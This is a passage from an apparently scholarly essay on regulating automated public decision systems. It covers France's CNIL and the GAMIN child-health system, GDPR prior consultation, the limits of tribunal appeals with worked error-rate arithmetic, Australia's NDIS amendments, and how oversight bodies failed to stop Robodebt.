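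The CNIL's objections were mostly about the quality of the method. The model contained "factors of uncertainty", as many practitioners had told the commission, and experts did not agree on the national table of criteria. The system mixed objective facts with doctors' personal judgements, and medical findings with social and administrative ones. Doctors filled in the certificates unevenly. The computer was also slow, so health teams sometimes had to decide which children to follow before the forms arrived. Hoffsaes quotes a harsher passage from the opinion, which called the system's main function "either questionable, or useless or unused". The CNIL also pointed out that the 1970 law had not expressly provided for computers. The commission did allow the ministry to keep using the data for anonymous statistics.

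Hoffsaes thought the refusal was bound to come, but that politics had made it easier. The CNIL had long been split between members who wanted a ban and members who wanted conditions. It ruled just after the political majority changed in 1981, at a time when its mild opinion on the national identity card had raised doubts about its independence from the interior ministry. GAMIN had many opponents and only the health ministry behind it. She also notes that the hearings did not include the local child health doctors who liked the system, because the ministry had not asked them to speak. The ministry's designers had assumed that the CNIL would ask for a few adjustments.

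The refusal did not switch GAMIN off that day. The CNIL gave the ministry a year to change it and later added six months. The ministry used the time to redesign the system rather than seek an override. According to the CNIL's *4e rapport annuel 1982-1983*, existing files on priority children had to be destroyed, and the printing of new forms had stopped by June 1982. In December the ministry submitted three linked requests:

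- A permanent system with two unconnected files, one holding names and addresses for following up individual children and the other holding medical and social data without names. The computer would no longer pick out children at risk, and the ministry would destroy the named records when a child turned six.
- A three-year experiment in ten départements with a coded key, which let researchers follow a child's health from birth to the age of two. Someone who knew the child's identity could reach the medical file, but nobody could work back from the file to the child.
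- A modified version of the old system for the 34 départements that already used GAMIN, because the ministry expected to need three or four years to replace it.

The CNIL approved all three on 15 March 1983. It removed one of the ministry's own safeguards, a local supervisory committee that would have given families, health workers and social workers a say, reasoning that it could already carry out local checks itself. It had very few staff to do so at the time.

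Four months later the CNIL approved SAGE, a local variant of GAMIN in Meurthe-et-Moselle. A medical centre there printed a sheet on every child, and comparing it with a grid drawn up by the local child health doctor revealed anomalies. The CNIL stressed that the doctor, not the computer, decided what to do next, but it had said much the same about GAMIN's forms in 1981. The clearest remaining differences are that SAGE kept identifying and medical data in separate files and printed a sheet for every child, not only for those the program selected. An agency could have learned from these two opinions how to redesign a selection tool to win approval.

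### How much did negotiation change?

The CNIL acknowledged that refusals like GAMIN were rare. In the foreword to its *7e rapport d'activité* (1987), which covers 1986, it argued that counting refusals misses most of its influence. It wrote that it had got many projects adapted to the law through discussions beforehand and the reservations in its opinions.

The CNIL's own case files give good evidence that it influenced systems in ways a count of refusals would miss. It objected to a question about unmarried couples in the 1982 census. It also rejected the statistics office's argument that its computer files fell outside the law because they held no names, since the files held questionnaire numbers that could be matched to the named paper forms. It accepted the existing national population register, which covered 50 million people, but opposed wording in a draft decree that would have made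 the register's number a "national identity number", the idea that had caused the outcry over SAFARI. It also limited what the interior ministry could record about the work of foreign residents.

Outsiders have trouble checking the claim, however. The official journal printed the final regulation, which mentioned that the agency had consulted the CNIL but not what had changed as a result. The CNIL wrote up the changes itself and chose which cases to describe. It also did not always get its way on timing. The commissioner handling the foreign residents' file resigned from the case after the press reported interior ministry statements that the system was already in place. The finance ministry missed the CNIL's three-month deadline for issuing the decree on the population register.

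Hoffsaes's study adds a reason for caution, because it suggests that much of the pressure on GAMIN came from outside the commission. The CNIL drew on objections that social workers, unions and local councils had spent years gathering. Without those objections, it would have had little more than the ministry's description of the system. But her account also supports the idea that the prospect of a check changes behaviour, since the ministry stopped extending GAMIN to new areas while it waited for the 1978 law to take effect.

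Together, the French cases show that negotiation often improved the data in a system, but they are much weaker evidence that it improved the decisions. The CNIL judged a system's method in depth in GAMIN, where vocal opponents had already done much of the work of assessing it.

### Why the permits went away

Both procedures dated from a time when computers were large and few. In France, the deadline for declaring existing files was 31 December 1981. According to the CNIL's *3ème rapport d'activité* (1983), nearly 80,000 declarations arrived between 20 and 31 December, adding to the 30,000 or so it already had. The CNIL assigned one extra person to data entry until June and decided for the time being not to report latecomers to prosecutors. Two staff members handled inspections.

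Most of this paperwork was no use for checking state power. The CNIL had written standard rules for common types of file, and a body whose file fitted them only had to declare that it complied. By the time of the CNIL's fourth annual report, these rules covered 92 per cent of declarations, mostly for payroll, customers and suppliers. In March 1982 the Conseil d'État annulled the payroll rule after a trade union confederation challenged it, and the CNIL had to write to about 45,000 organisations to ask what data they held. Meanwhile, the CNIL found that suspiciously few declarations came from some heavily computerised sectors, including education, health and social services, where the files were most sensitive.

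Sweden tried to fix the problem earlier and more thoroughly. From 1982 the Board required a permit only for especially sensitive registers. For everything else, a keeper notified the Board and paid an annual fee for a general licence, which covered any number of ordinary files. The number of licences rose from 8,500 in 1983 to more than 38,500 in 1990. The reform was supposed to free staff for inspections, but permit applications kept rising and the Board carried out fewer inspections. Regeringen's report attributes this to the spread of computers and the difficulty of drawing a clear line between sensitive and harmless files.

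By November 1988 the Board itself wanted to move away from permits. It told the justice ministry that most applications raised questions it had already settled, and that advising the people who ran files did more for privacy than issuing permits, which tied up its staff. It expected personal computers to become as common as telephones in the 1990s, and thought it could no longer examine every file in advance. This is strong evidence against the permits, because regulators seldom ask to give up a power. Parliament abolished them with a law that took effect in October 1998. People who ran files still had to notify the Board of automated processing, with many exceptions, but only processing with special risks was checked in advance.

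That law followed a 1995 European directive, which France did not implement until August 2004. The French reform ended the rule that every public system needed a CNIL opinion. It still required one for certain types, such as police and security files, but the government could now override an unfavourable opinion on such a file without the agreement of the Conseil d'État, as long as it published the opinion.

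The GDPR, which has applied since 2018, finally removed the general duty to notify. An agency planning risky processing now writes its own impact assessment, which describes the system, assesses its dangers and lists the safeguards. Article 36, which Clarip's *GDPR Article 36 (Full Text)* reproduces, requires the agency to consult the regulator first if the assessment shows that the system would be high-risk without safeguards. Read literally, that could cover every dangerous system, but regulators follow a narrower reading suggested by the regulation's preamble, under which the agency has to consult only if a high risk remains after its safeguards. The regulator then has eight weeks to give advice, or up to fourteen in complex cases.

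The agency, rather than the regulator, now decides whether a system needs outside scrutiny. In 1980 the health ministry had to submit GAMIN to the CNIL even if it thought the system was safe. Under the present rules the ministry would write the risk assessment itself. Its own inspectors had recommended strengthening the system, and its officials might well have concluded that medical secrecy and a doctor's final say reduced the risk enough. An agency that overestimates its safeguards is therefore the least likely to ask the regulator for advice.

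The number of prior consultations is hard to establish because the GDPR does not require regulators to publish it in their annual reports. For *The requests for prior consultation*, Osiej and Czarnecki (2020) wrote to regulators in EU countries and could count only the requests reported by those that replied. A low number could mean either that agencies had made their systems safer or that they had overrated their own safeguards.

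Learned models make the old permits look more attractive but less practical. The CNIL could read GAMIN's table of criteria and ask doctors whether they agreed with it. A learned model has no such table, so a regulator would need test results as well as documents. The agency can also retrain the model on new cases, so that the version in use is no longer the one the regulator examined. Sweden's rule that every change needed a new permit would deal with that, but it would bring back the flood of applications. Anyone who wants to restore prior checks for AI has to decide which changes are big enough to require a new check.

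According to *Article 36 prior consultation*, the GDPR still lets national law require agencies to get the regulator's permission for work in the public interest, including social protection and public health. A country could therefore require prior approval for benefit software alone, without again requiring it for payroll files.

The French government still asks the CNIL about some systems in advance, though it now often wants an answer quickly. The health ministry requested an opinion on its swine flu vaccination file on 24 September 2009, and the CNIL's *Délibération n° 2009-569 du 1er octobre 2009* (2009) followed a week later. The CNIL's *Délibération no 2020-051 du 8 mai 2020* (2020) gave an opinion on the draft decree for the government's Covid information systems while the underlying law was still a bill. The certificates that supplied GAMIN's data are still in use. Under French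 Business Law's *Article L2132-3*, a translation of the current health code, doctors send them to the local child health service, and the health ministry can receive the data for statistics only under an order made after a CNIL opinion.

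## Can case-by-case appeals correct a faulty system?

Now that most requirements for advance permission are gone, people usually discover a fault in government software after it has produced a wrong decision about them. A review tribunal can correct that decision without examining the software, even if it is a machine-learning model that nobody can explain, because the tribunal hears the person, finds the facts again and applies the law to them. But this doesn't fix the software, which goes on making the same mistake in other people's cases.

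### Counting the errors that appeals miss

Appeals can leave most of a system's errors uncorrected. In a hypothetical agency, software makes 100,000 decisions a year and gets 5 per cent of them wrong, harming 5,000 people. If 4 per cent of those people appeal and 80 per cent of the appeals succeed, the tribunal hears 200 cases and corrects 160 decisions, leaving 4,840 wrong decisions in place. If the tribunal has 100 members who share the cases equally, each hears two a year. A member who saw the same mistake in both might suspect a pattern, but could not tell whether it had affected two people or 5,000.

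The share of tribunal appeals that succeed would not show the error rate either, because people whose decisions were correct also appeal. Suppose 800 such people appeal and all lose.

| | Only wronged people appeal | 800 others appeal too |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions by the software | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Appeals | 200 | 1,000 |
| Successful appeals | 160 | 160 |
| Success rate | 80% | 16% |
| Wrong decisions that stand | 4,840 | 4,840 |

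An agency could cite the 16 per cent as proof that its software works well, and a critic could cite the 80 per cent as proof that the same software is a disaster.

An auditor can estimate the error rate directly from a random sample. Say the auditor randomly picks 400 of the 100,000 decisions, works out the right answer in each, and finds that about 20 are wrong. The usual margin of error is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the error rate and n is the sample size. With p at 0.05 and n at 400, the margin is about 2.1 percentage points. The auditor could therefore report an error rate of roughly 3 to 7 per cent, and would be right about 19 times out of 20. A sample of 400 would be almost as precise if the agency made ten million decisions a year.

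Auditing the sample takes more work than hearing the appeals. The sample contains twice as many cases as the 200 appeals from wronged people, and the auditor has to contact the people concerned because the agency's file may contain only the data that caused the software's error. The audit directly corrects only 20 decisions, while the tribunal corrects 160. But if most of the 20 errors have one cause, the agency can search its records for everyone else affected by it.

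Sampling can also miss faults. A fault that affects one decision in 1,000 harms 100 people at this agency, but a sample of 400 has a two-in-three chance of including none of them. Unequal error rates are also hard to detect, which matters especially for learned models. If a minority makes up 5 per cent of claimants, only about 20 of its members will be in the sample. The auditor would expect one wrong decision among them at a 5 per cent error rate and two at a 10 per cent rate, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Checking whether the software treats the group worse requires a larger, separate sample of its members.

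An auditor also has to know the right answer. Moira Kemp, the invented claimant, lost her benefit because the program applied the agency's misreading of the law and counted her late wages in the wrong month. If the agency sampled its decisions using the same misreading, it would mark hers as correct. She or someone like her would have to win an appeal before an auditor had the right standard to apply. Appeals are better for settling what the law requires, while samples are better for finding out how often the software departs from it.

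Brennan, Sacher and Santow (2026), in *Inquiry into the National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment*, told a Senate committee that the Australian National Audit Office had estimated age pension underpayments at $1.33 billion and overpayments at $3.67 billion between July 2021 and June 2024. Counting appeals could not have produced these whole-program totals, though they do not show how much of the mispayment the pension software caused.

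### Who appeals, and who wins

New tribunal cases against the agency that runs Australia's National Disability Insurance Scheme rose by 77 per cent in the year to June 2025, according to Brennan and colleagues at the Human Technology Institute in Sydney. The agency's decision changed in 73 per cent of cases. In Britain, claimants have for years won roughly 70 per cent of hearings about personal independence payment, the main disability benefit for people of working age, but at most about one in ten initial decisions on that benefit has gone to appeal.

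At these rates an appeal is well worth making, but it does not follow that 70 per cent of all decisions were wrong, because people with strong cases are more likely to persist and new medical evidence can change the result. Officials made most of these decisions by judging how a disability affects someone, so the rates measure disagreement over judgement more than faults in software.

The Australian figure also includes cases settled before a final hearing. According to the Queensland Law Handbook, most disability cases end in such an agreement with the agency, and the tribunal then issues a decision that puts it into effect. Settling gets the applicant help sooner, but an agency that settles the cases it is most likely to lose avoids a reasoned ruling that other claimants could use.

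Many people give up before they reach a tribunal. Australia's Administrative Review Tribunal can usually look at a disability insurance decision only after the agency has reviewed it internally, though it may be able to step in if the agency takes more than 90 days. Internal reviews of social security decisions had no such time limit when National Legal Aid asked for one in its *NLA Submission to the Administrative Review Council Social Security Inquiry* (2025), and a claimant who cannot pay the rent may not be able to wait indefinitely.

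A family can win repeatedly without changing how the agency decides. Head Topics' *NDIS Funding for Disabled Children at Risk* describes the parents of a six-year-old girl with cerebral palsy who have appealed against her support plans five times in five years. Each time, the tribunal ordered more support or the agency agreed to it, but the next plan fell short again. The parents represented themselves almost throughout, while the agency spent more than $330,000 on the latest dispute. This is only one family's experience, and officials drew up the plans, but a program that repeated its calculation each year could put a claimant through the same cycle.

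A raw count of complaints is an even weaker guide. Australia's aged care system uses the Integrated Assessment Tool, a rule-based program, to place older people in one of eight funding classes. Assessors can override its result only in a few set circumstances. Davy's *First Robodebt, now NDIS & aged care* reports that about 800 people had asked for a review by late March 2026, but without the number of people assessed, nobody can tell whether that is a lot. The minister defended the tool by saying that the previous system had misallocated $4 billion. That is a reason to replace the old system, but it doesn't show that the new one is accurate.

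### Rulings that reached the system

Some tribunals have changed a whole system, usually because the case was about the system itself. In 1989 and 1990 Britain introduced the community charge, a flat-rate local tax on adults that most people called the poll tax. Each council had to compile a register of everyone who owed it. Hansard's *HC Deb 13 July 1989 vol 156 c648W* (1989) records that officials who kept the register on a computer had to apply to the Data Protection Registrar, who ran Britain's privacy commission. The Registrar could refuse an application if the register was likely to break the data protection rules.

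Councils could appeal to a specialist body, the Data Protection Tribunal, and several did in 1990. *Community Charge Registration Officer of Rhondda Borough Council v Data Protection Registrar* concerned dates of birth. The Registrar had refused the Welsh council's application because its database was likely to break the rule that personal data must be adequate, relevant and not excessive for their purpose. Nobody from the council came to the hearing. The tribunal agreed that the council did not need everyone's date of birth, although it could record those of people about to turn 18, who would soon have to pay.

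Three English councils wanted to record what kind of property people lived in. The Data Protection Tribunal heard their cases together in September 1990, in *Community Charge Registration Officer of Runnymede Borough Council v Data Protection Registrar*. It accepted that an official might need such details in particular cases, but found that holding them routinely was excessive.

The councils brought these cases because the Registrar had objected to their databases, so no taxpayer had to complain or prove harm, and the rulings covered everyone on the registers. The Registrar could also use the tribunal's reasoning in dealing with other councils, though it did not formally bind later tribunals. The rulings would carry over well to learned models, because a limit on the data that goes into a system applies however the system uses that data. The rulings did not address whether anyone's tax bill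 was right.

The tribunal had the same advantage when it turned to private credit agencies, which searched their records by address. The Data Protection Tribunal's decision in *Credit and Data Marketing Services Limited v Data Protection Registrar* gives the example of a Mrs Jones, whose application for credit brought up the records of anyone listed at her address, whatever their name. The Registrar had ordered Equifax, another agency, to stop supplying information about people who had merely lived at the applicant's address. In *Equifax Europe Ltd v Data Protection Registrar* (1991), the tribunal kept the core of this ban but narrowed it. If Mrs Jones had been able to appeal against a refusal of credit, she could have won without changing how the searches worked.

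A British court gave a well-known ruling on an automated benefit calculation in a dispute much like Moira Kemp's. Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, depends on the wages a person receives in each monthly assessment period. Employers report wages electronically, and a program uses the reported payment dates. Danielle Johnson and three other working mothers had paydays close to the end of their periods. When a weekend or holiday brought a payday forward, the program counted two months' wages in one period and none in the next, so their income swung from month to month. They also lost part of the earnings allowance meant to make work worthwhile.

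The women won in the High Court in 2019 because the court found that the department had misread its own regulations. The Court of Appeal disagreed in 2020, holding that the regulations required the result the program produced. But it decided that the minister had acted irrationally by refusing to make an exception for people in their position, despite the government's arguments about the cost of changing an automated system. The government then amended the regulations so that officials could move a payment into another period.

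Moira could win at a tribunal because the program in her case had departed from the law. The program in Johnson's case had followed the law, so a tribunal that had to apply the regulations would have had great difficulty helping her. The power to find the minister's choice irrational is also narrow. Sharon Pantellerisco, who brought a similar challenge, was paid every four weeks, so in most months she appeared to earn too little to escape a cap on her benefits. In 2021 the Court of Appeal rejected her challenge, accepting that the government could choose a simple monthly calculation even though it produced a harsh result for her.

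Ordinary tribunals can also make rulings that bind other cases, if someone appeals to the right level. In Britain a claimant's appeal goes first to the First-tier Tribunal, whose decisions do not bind other cases. An appeal on a point of law then goes to the Upper Tribunal, whose rulings bind the First-tier Tribunal and the officials who decide claims. Publication matters just as much. Australian tribunal members rejected the Robodebt method, but the tribunal did not publish their decisions, so other claimants could not cite them.

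A precedent usually helps future claimants more than past ones. Under Britain's Social Security Act 1998, when the Upper Tribunal or a court finds that officials have misread benefit law, the ruling generally applies to other claimants only from the date it was made. For the period before that, the law treats the officials' mistaken reading as correct. Precedent can also spread a mistake, as when the highest Dutch administrative court for years upheld the tax authority's harsh reading of childcare benefit law.

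### When the law fixes the amount

In Johnson's case, the regulations specified how to count her wages. Australia has gone further with disability insurance, where a formula will set a person's whole budget and the tribunal will also have to use it.

The National Disability Insurance Scheme costs more than $50 billion a year and pays for support such as personal care, therapy and equipment. Under the old approach, officials decided which supports were reasonable and necessary for each person, and the tribunal could review each disputed support. Amendments in 2024 created a different method, which the Department of Social Services described as a needs assessment followed by a calculation of the total budget. The *National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Act* (2026), which became law in August, changed the method again. The new plans start on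 1 April 2027, according to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Final changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations)* (2026).

An assessor will first report on the person's disability support needs. The agency must then calculate the budget using a method set by government rules. According to the government's explanation of the changes in Parliament of Australia's *Revised Explanatory Memorandum* (2026), the rules can sort people into levels of need, set an amount of money for each level and cap the amount for a type of support. The amount can be less than the support costs.

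Suppose the rules give $60,000 a year to people at level three and $80,000 to those at level four. A man at level three pays $75,000 a year for his care. If the tribunal finds that the assessor overlooked his need for help at night, it can arrange a replacement assessment, which might move him to level four. But if he does belong at level three, his budget stays at $60,000, even if the tribunal is convinced that he needs all the care he pays for.

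The government says his appeal rights have not changed. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Reviews and appeals under the new way of planning* (2026) explains that the tribunal will still have the original official's powers and follow the same rules. It can check whether the assessment was accurate and whether the official applied the method correctly. It can also reconsider who manages the money and how the person may spend it. A replacement assessment can cover all or part of the original, and may raise or lower the person's assessed needs.

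The department says it wanted a new method because there was no standard way of recording what people needed, which led to inconsistent decisions and more disputes at the tribunal. The Law Council of Australia's *NDIS rules* (2026) reports that an independent review in 2023 found the old process confusing, frustrating and even traumatic. The government also wants to control spending, and in January 2026 it agreed with the states to reduce the scheme's annual growth to 5 or 6 per cent, or lower.

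Critics draw the opposite conclusion from the same rise in appeals. Brennan and colleagues argue that a 73 per cent rate of changed decisions proves the tribunal is an essential safeguard, and that the government should fix the decisions people are appealing against. They also argue that the tribunal will no longer be able to amend a plan directly and will have to order another assessment instead. Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, likewise objects in The New Daily's *We said 'never again' after Robodebt* that a reviewer "can only instruct that another assessment take place" and have the system decide again.

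The critics go slightly too far, because the tribunal can correct a misapplied formula and arrange a new assessment itself. But they are right that an appeal covers much less when the method fixes the amount. Merits review used to include asking whether the money was enough for the person. Under a fixed method, the tribunal can ask only whether the agency put the right information into the formula and calculated correctly.

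The limit on the tribunal comes from the budget rules, so it would exist even if an official did the calculation by hand. A computer makes it easier to apply a detailed formula to hundreds of thousands of people.

### The dispute over "evaluative determinations"

A separate part of the 2026 Act allows the agency's chief executive to arrange for programs to make decisions, including decisions that involve an "evaluative determination". That term covers exercising a discretion, making an evaluative judgement or forming a state of mind. Forming a state of mind can be very simple. For example, the agency can pay a claim only if the chief executive is satisfied that it arrived in time, which a program can establish by comparing two dates.

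Before a program can make such a determination, the chief executive must publish an instrument that lists the circumstances and the answer that must always follow from them. The circumstances have to be objective enough for a program to recognise, and all other cases go to a person. After criticism during the Senate inquiry, the government added a requirement to publish a draft of each instrument seven days before making it.

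The government's main reason for automating decisions is that the agency processes about 660,000 payment claims a day and cannot check them all by hand. It also argues that automation leaves accountability intact, because the law treats the program's decision as the chief executive's own. Anyone who could have appealed against a human decision can still appeal. The chief executive can also replace a wrong result, but cannot delegate that power.

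Brennan and colleagues object that, to their knowledge, no earlier Australian law expressly authorised software to exercise discretion. They argue that disabled people's circumstances often do not fit categories chosen in advance, and that Parliament cannot veto the instruments. They also think that if only the chief executive could replace a program's decision, a long queue would form, and the chief executive would have no duty to consider anyone's request. The Law Council of Australia's *National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill* called for careful scrutiny of automated decisions in light of Robodebt, and for more legal aid.

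The requirement for objective circumstances answers much of the first objection for the provisions on the initial list, which mostly concern paying claims. For example, whether a claim is late doesn't depend on who checks the date. The objection is stronger against the minister's power to add provisions, which is subject to a parliamentary veto. The government left the new budget calculations off the initial list because it had not finished designing the process, but the minister could add them later.

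The instrument would be a poor fit for a learned model, which produces a score rather than a fixed answer to listed circumstances. But the government says a program that only recommends an outcome to an official generally does not need this authority. So a learned model could still influence decisions if officials usually accepted its recommendations.

The Act also makes it harder to use an individual case to challenge a badly run system. The chief executive must take all reasonable steps to ensure that a program makes only decisions the law allows, but failing to do so does not make the program's decisions invalid. A claimant who proves that the agency never tested its program will still have to show that something was wrong with the decision itself. The government argues that a different rule could make the validity of thousands of payments a day uncertain, and points out that judicial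 review remains available.

The Act requires an independent review of the changes, including their effect on appeal rights, alongside another review that must begin in October 2027. The first new plans start only six months earlier. Applicants usually have to go through the agency's internal review before reaching the tribunal, so the reviewers may have few tribunal rulings on the new budgets to examine.

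## Why did Australia's oversight bodies not stop Robodebt?

While Robodebt was running, Australian tribunal members rejected its method in individual appeals, the Ombudsman investigated it twice, and the privacy regulator assessed how it handled data. None of this stopped the scheme, which ran from July 2015 to November 2019 and ended only when the government was about to lose in court.

In 2022 a new government set up a royal commission, a public inquiry that can compel evidence, under Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland. Tasmanian Times' *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) reprints her preface and overview, and the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023) sets out the findings chapter by chapter. Although the government that appointed Holmes came from the party opposed to the one that ran Robodebt,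 her findings rest largely on officials' own emails and legal advice, drawn from more than 958,000 documents.

### A year's wages divided by 26

Centrelink pays by the fortnight, and by law each payment depends on what the person earned in that fortnight. The tax office's figures give only the total each employer paid and the period the employer named, which could be a whole year even if the person worked for three months of it. The Department of Human Services, which ran Centrelink, had long compared these totals with what people had declared. Each year its officers checked about 20,000 files with large discrepancies by hand, and asked employers for details if necessary, before raising a debt.

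Robodebt dropped most of that work. The department listed 866,857 possible overpayments from the three financial years to June 2013 and planned to ask recipients to explain the discrepancies online. If someone did not reply, or agreed with the yearly total, the software divided the total evenly among the fortnights in the employer's period. It then recalculated the benefit using those averaged wages and billed the person for the difference, often with a 10 per cent penalty.

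Suppose a woman spends 13 fortnights on benefit without earning anything, then finds a job that pays $2,000 a fortnight, stops claiming, and works for the other 13 fortnights of the year. She was entitled to every payment she received. Her employer reports $26,000 for the year, so averaging assigns $1,000 to every fortnight. If the rules ignore the first $100 of wages each fortnight and reduce the benefit by 50 cents for each dollar above that, the software would calculate that Centrelink had overpaid her by ($1,000 − $100) × 0.5 = $450 in each of her 13 fortnights on benefit. It would bill her for $450 × 13 = $5,850, or $6,435 with the penalty.

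The debt appears because averaging spreads wages she earned after she stopped receiving benefits over the months when she earned nothing. The program that stopped the benefit of Moira Kemp, the invented claimant, put one late payment in the wrong month, but Robodebt could misplace a whole year's pay.

Averaging is accurate for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight. The Commission accepted that officials could use it if other evidence, such as the person's own confirmation, showed a regular income. Before Robodebt, officials seldom used it, and usually with that kind of evidence. Without such evidence, averaging was very unreliable. In 2014 the department compared debts calculated by averaging with debts its staff had calculated by hand, and just over 95 per cent differed.

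The scheme also relied on people correcting the figures, and many did not. In a 2015 pilot, about 60 per cent did not respond to the department. Some letters went to old addresses. The department left the compliance team's phone number off the letters so that people would have to reply online. It asked about wages from as long as five years earlier, although its website had told people to keep payslips for only six months. By late January 2017, 99,404 people, or 76 per cent of those who had been through the online system, had debts based on averaging.

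By then the press was reporting many false debts, including some that people first heard about from debt collectors. The Commission took evidence from the mothers of two young men who had died by suicide after being caught up in the scheme. In response to the criticism, the department added a manual step before software could calculate an averaged debt. This did little to correct the central error, because the department kept using averaging.

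Officials had known of the legal problem from the beginning. In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefit law, advised that a debt based on averaging might not be consistent with the legislation. In a February 2015 minute, officials warned ministers that the plan would need a change in the law. Within weeks, officials wrote a Cabinet proposal that left out averaging and stated that no legislation was required. The oversight bodies therefore had to obtain and act on existing advice, rather than discover the flaw themselves.

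### The tribunal's unpublished rulings

People could appeal a Robodebt to the first level of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal. Many never did, partly because the notices did not explain how the software had calculated the debt. Those who appealed could win if a tribunal member asked whether there was evidence of what they had earned.

Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal, gave the most important ruling on 8 March 2017. He decided that averaged tax data could not prove an overpayment or create a debt. He ordered the department to recalculate the person's entitlement from fortnightly pay records, which it had the legal power to obtain. Bill Shorten, the minister for government services after the change of government, told parliament that such rulings had begun in 2016 and Carney had made five of them. The Commission's overview mentions only "a number of decisions".

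The department carried out the orders in individual cases and went on averaging everyone else's wages. It did not appeal against Carney's ruling, and two of its lawyers had concluded that the ruling contained no legal error. The law required the head of Social Services to apply policy with "due regard" to relevant tribunal decisions, and the two departments had agreed to refer significant cases to each other. Officials should have appealed if they thought Carney was wrong, and otherwise reconsidered the scheme.

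Avoiding an appeal also kept the argument private, because the tribunal did not publish first-level decisions. An appeal to the second level would have made the cases public, as The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* explains. The New Daily's *Flawed assumptions underpinned robodebt* (2023) quotes an email in which an official warned that not appealing against a "zero-debt" decision would "open up Pandora's box". Elizabeth Bundy, who was in charge of appeals at Human Services, told the Commission that she had never read the key ruling, according to The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023). In 2018 Social Services dropped an appeal in another case, after an internal memo had noted that a hearing would make the question of legality public.

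The department said that tribunal members disagreed about averaging, so it was free to prefer the members who accepted it. This argument has some merit, since one first-level decision does not bind the next member. But members had little chance of reaching a common view, because they could not read each other's decisions and the department did not tell them about the rulings it had lost or its choice not to appeal. The Commonwealth argued that withholding this information did not breach its duty to act as a "model litigant", the standard of fairness that government lawyers must meet, but the Commission disagreed. The Commission also doubted that the department had avoided appeals out of concern for the welfare of the people who had won.

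Crikey put much of the blame on the previous government, which it accused of undermining the tribunal's independence and sidelining its oversight council. The council might well have noticed the pattern and raised it. The quality of the tribunal's members explains less, because several of them got the law right while the scheme was at its height. Their rulings did not stop the scheme because hardly anyone outside the department knew about them.

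Carney's reasoning would also matter for a machine-learning model. Such a model might estimate a person's fortnightly wages much more accurately than Robodebt did, but its estimate would still be based on other people's records, so a tribunal could still ask for payslips.

### What the Ombudsman knew

The Ombudsman opened an own-motion investigation in January 2017, whose scope included whether the scheme was lawful. The Commission concluded that Human Services and Social Services had both set out to deceive the Ombudsman's office.

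On 6 January, the acting head of Human Services asked for legal advice on averaging. The Commission found that Kathryn Campbell, the department's permanent head, told staff to stop working on the advice because she worried that the investigation might expose the scheme as unlawful. Social Services officials met the Ombudsman's staff on 16 January and did not mention the 2014 advice. They then asked one of the lawyers who had written it for a new opinion. She advised that the department could use averaging "as a last resort" if a person had not supplied information, but cited no statute or case. The Commission found that her advice was wrong and that pressure from a colleague had influenced it.

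On 19 February the Ombudsman's office asked Social Services for the legal basis of averaging. Staff drafted a reply with both opinions attached, but the Commission found that a deputy secretary decided to withhold the one from 2014. Human Services had separately given the Ombudsman's office the 2015 minute to ministers, which mentioned the need for legislation, and the office asked about it. On 1 March, about a week after withholding the 2014 opinion, Social Services sent both. It claimed that Human Services had changed the process to meet the lawyers' concerns by giving people a chance to correct the tax data, but the plan had included that chance from the start.

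By March 2017 the Ombudsman's office had one opinion that averaging might be unlawful, another that defended it without citing any law, and an implausible explanation of why they differed. It could have taken its own legal advice, compelled officials to answer questions or referred the issue to the tribunal, but it did none of these. Its staff drafted a passage about legality for the report, but the acting Ombudsman left it out. The office also seems not to have known about the tribunal rulings, although Carney had made his first by then.

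The head of Social Services then signed a letter stating that the system operated "in line with legislative requirements", without checking whether that was true. The Commission found that the Ombudsman gave the letter substantial weight. The Ombudsman's April 2017 report included it as an appendix.

In the report, the Ombudsman criticised the online system and the department's communication with the public, and made eight recommendations. But he also said he was satisfied that the system calculated debts accurately from the available information and that the department's business rules reflected the law. This amounted to checking the calculations against the department's own method. The $5,850 debt of the woman in the example would have passed that test, because the software would have followed its rules. Comparing the rules with the statute, or a sample of debts with payslips, would have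 given a different result.

Ministers and officials used the Ombudsman's report as proof that the scheme was lawful. Human Services told Michael Keenan, who became its minister in December 2017, that the legal basis was "sound" and that the Ombudsman had endorsed the system's ability to calculate debts accurately. The Commission said the Ombudsman's investigation "did more harm than good" and gave the scheme's defenders "a shield against criticism", as quoted in The Canberra Times' *Doubts over robodebt lawfulness should have been obvious*.

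The Ombudsman returned to Robodebt in late 2018 to see whether the department had carried out the recommendations. This time the draft report included a section on legality. In March 2019 Renée Leon, the new head of Human Services, objected that the section might influence a court case that had just begun, and wrote that the legal position was "not uncertain". The Ombudsman removed the section. Later that month government lawyers advised Leon's department that the woman who had brought the case had good prospects of winning. Leon did not correct what she had told the Ombudsman, and the final report came out in April without the section.

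The Ombudsman's office works mainly by cooperation, which the Commission agreed was important. Citing evidence from Iain Anderson, the Ombudsman by the time of the inquiry, the Commission made no formal recommendation about when the office should use its compulsory powers. But it thought the office had to be willing to take a stand. Parliament of Australia's *Introduction and key issues*, from a Senate committee's report, quotes the Commission's conclusion that deception by officials and "deficiencies in the Ombudsman's own processes" had together weakened the investigation.

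Deception explains why the Ombudsman's office got a false account, but not why it published a reassuring report in 2017 when it had both opinions, or why it deleted its own doubts two years later at the request of the department it was investigating. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) reported on six people whom the royal commission had referred to the Commission. According to Canberra Daily's *Revealed secret robodebt scandal report made public*, the Commission found that a former deputy secretary of Social Services had acted corruptly by misleading the Ombudsman. It did not refer the finding to prosecutors because there was too little admissible evidence.

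### The information commissioner and the 1990 Act

Robodebt depended on data matching, which Australia had regulated long before. Parliament of Australia's *Data-matching Program (Assistance and Tax) Act 1990* (1991) allowed benefit agencies to compare their records with the tax office's. Like the American law of 1988, it required an agency to notify a person and allow time for a reply before cutting or reclaiming a benefit because of a match. The privacy regulator could also issue binding rules under it. But these safeguards had a narrow reach. The OAIC (2021) notes that the rules cover only matching carried out under the Act, which generally means matching that uses tax file numbers.

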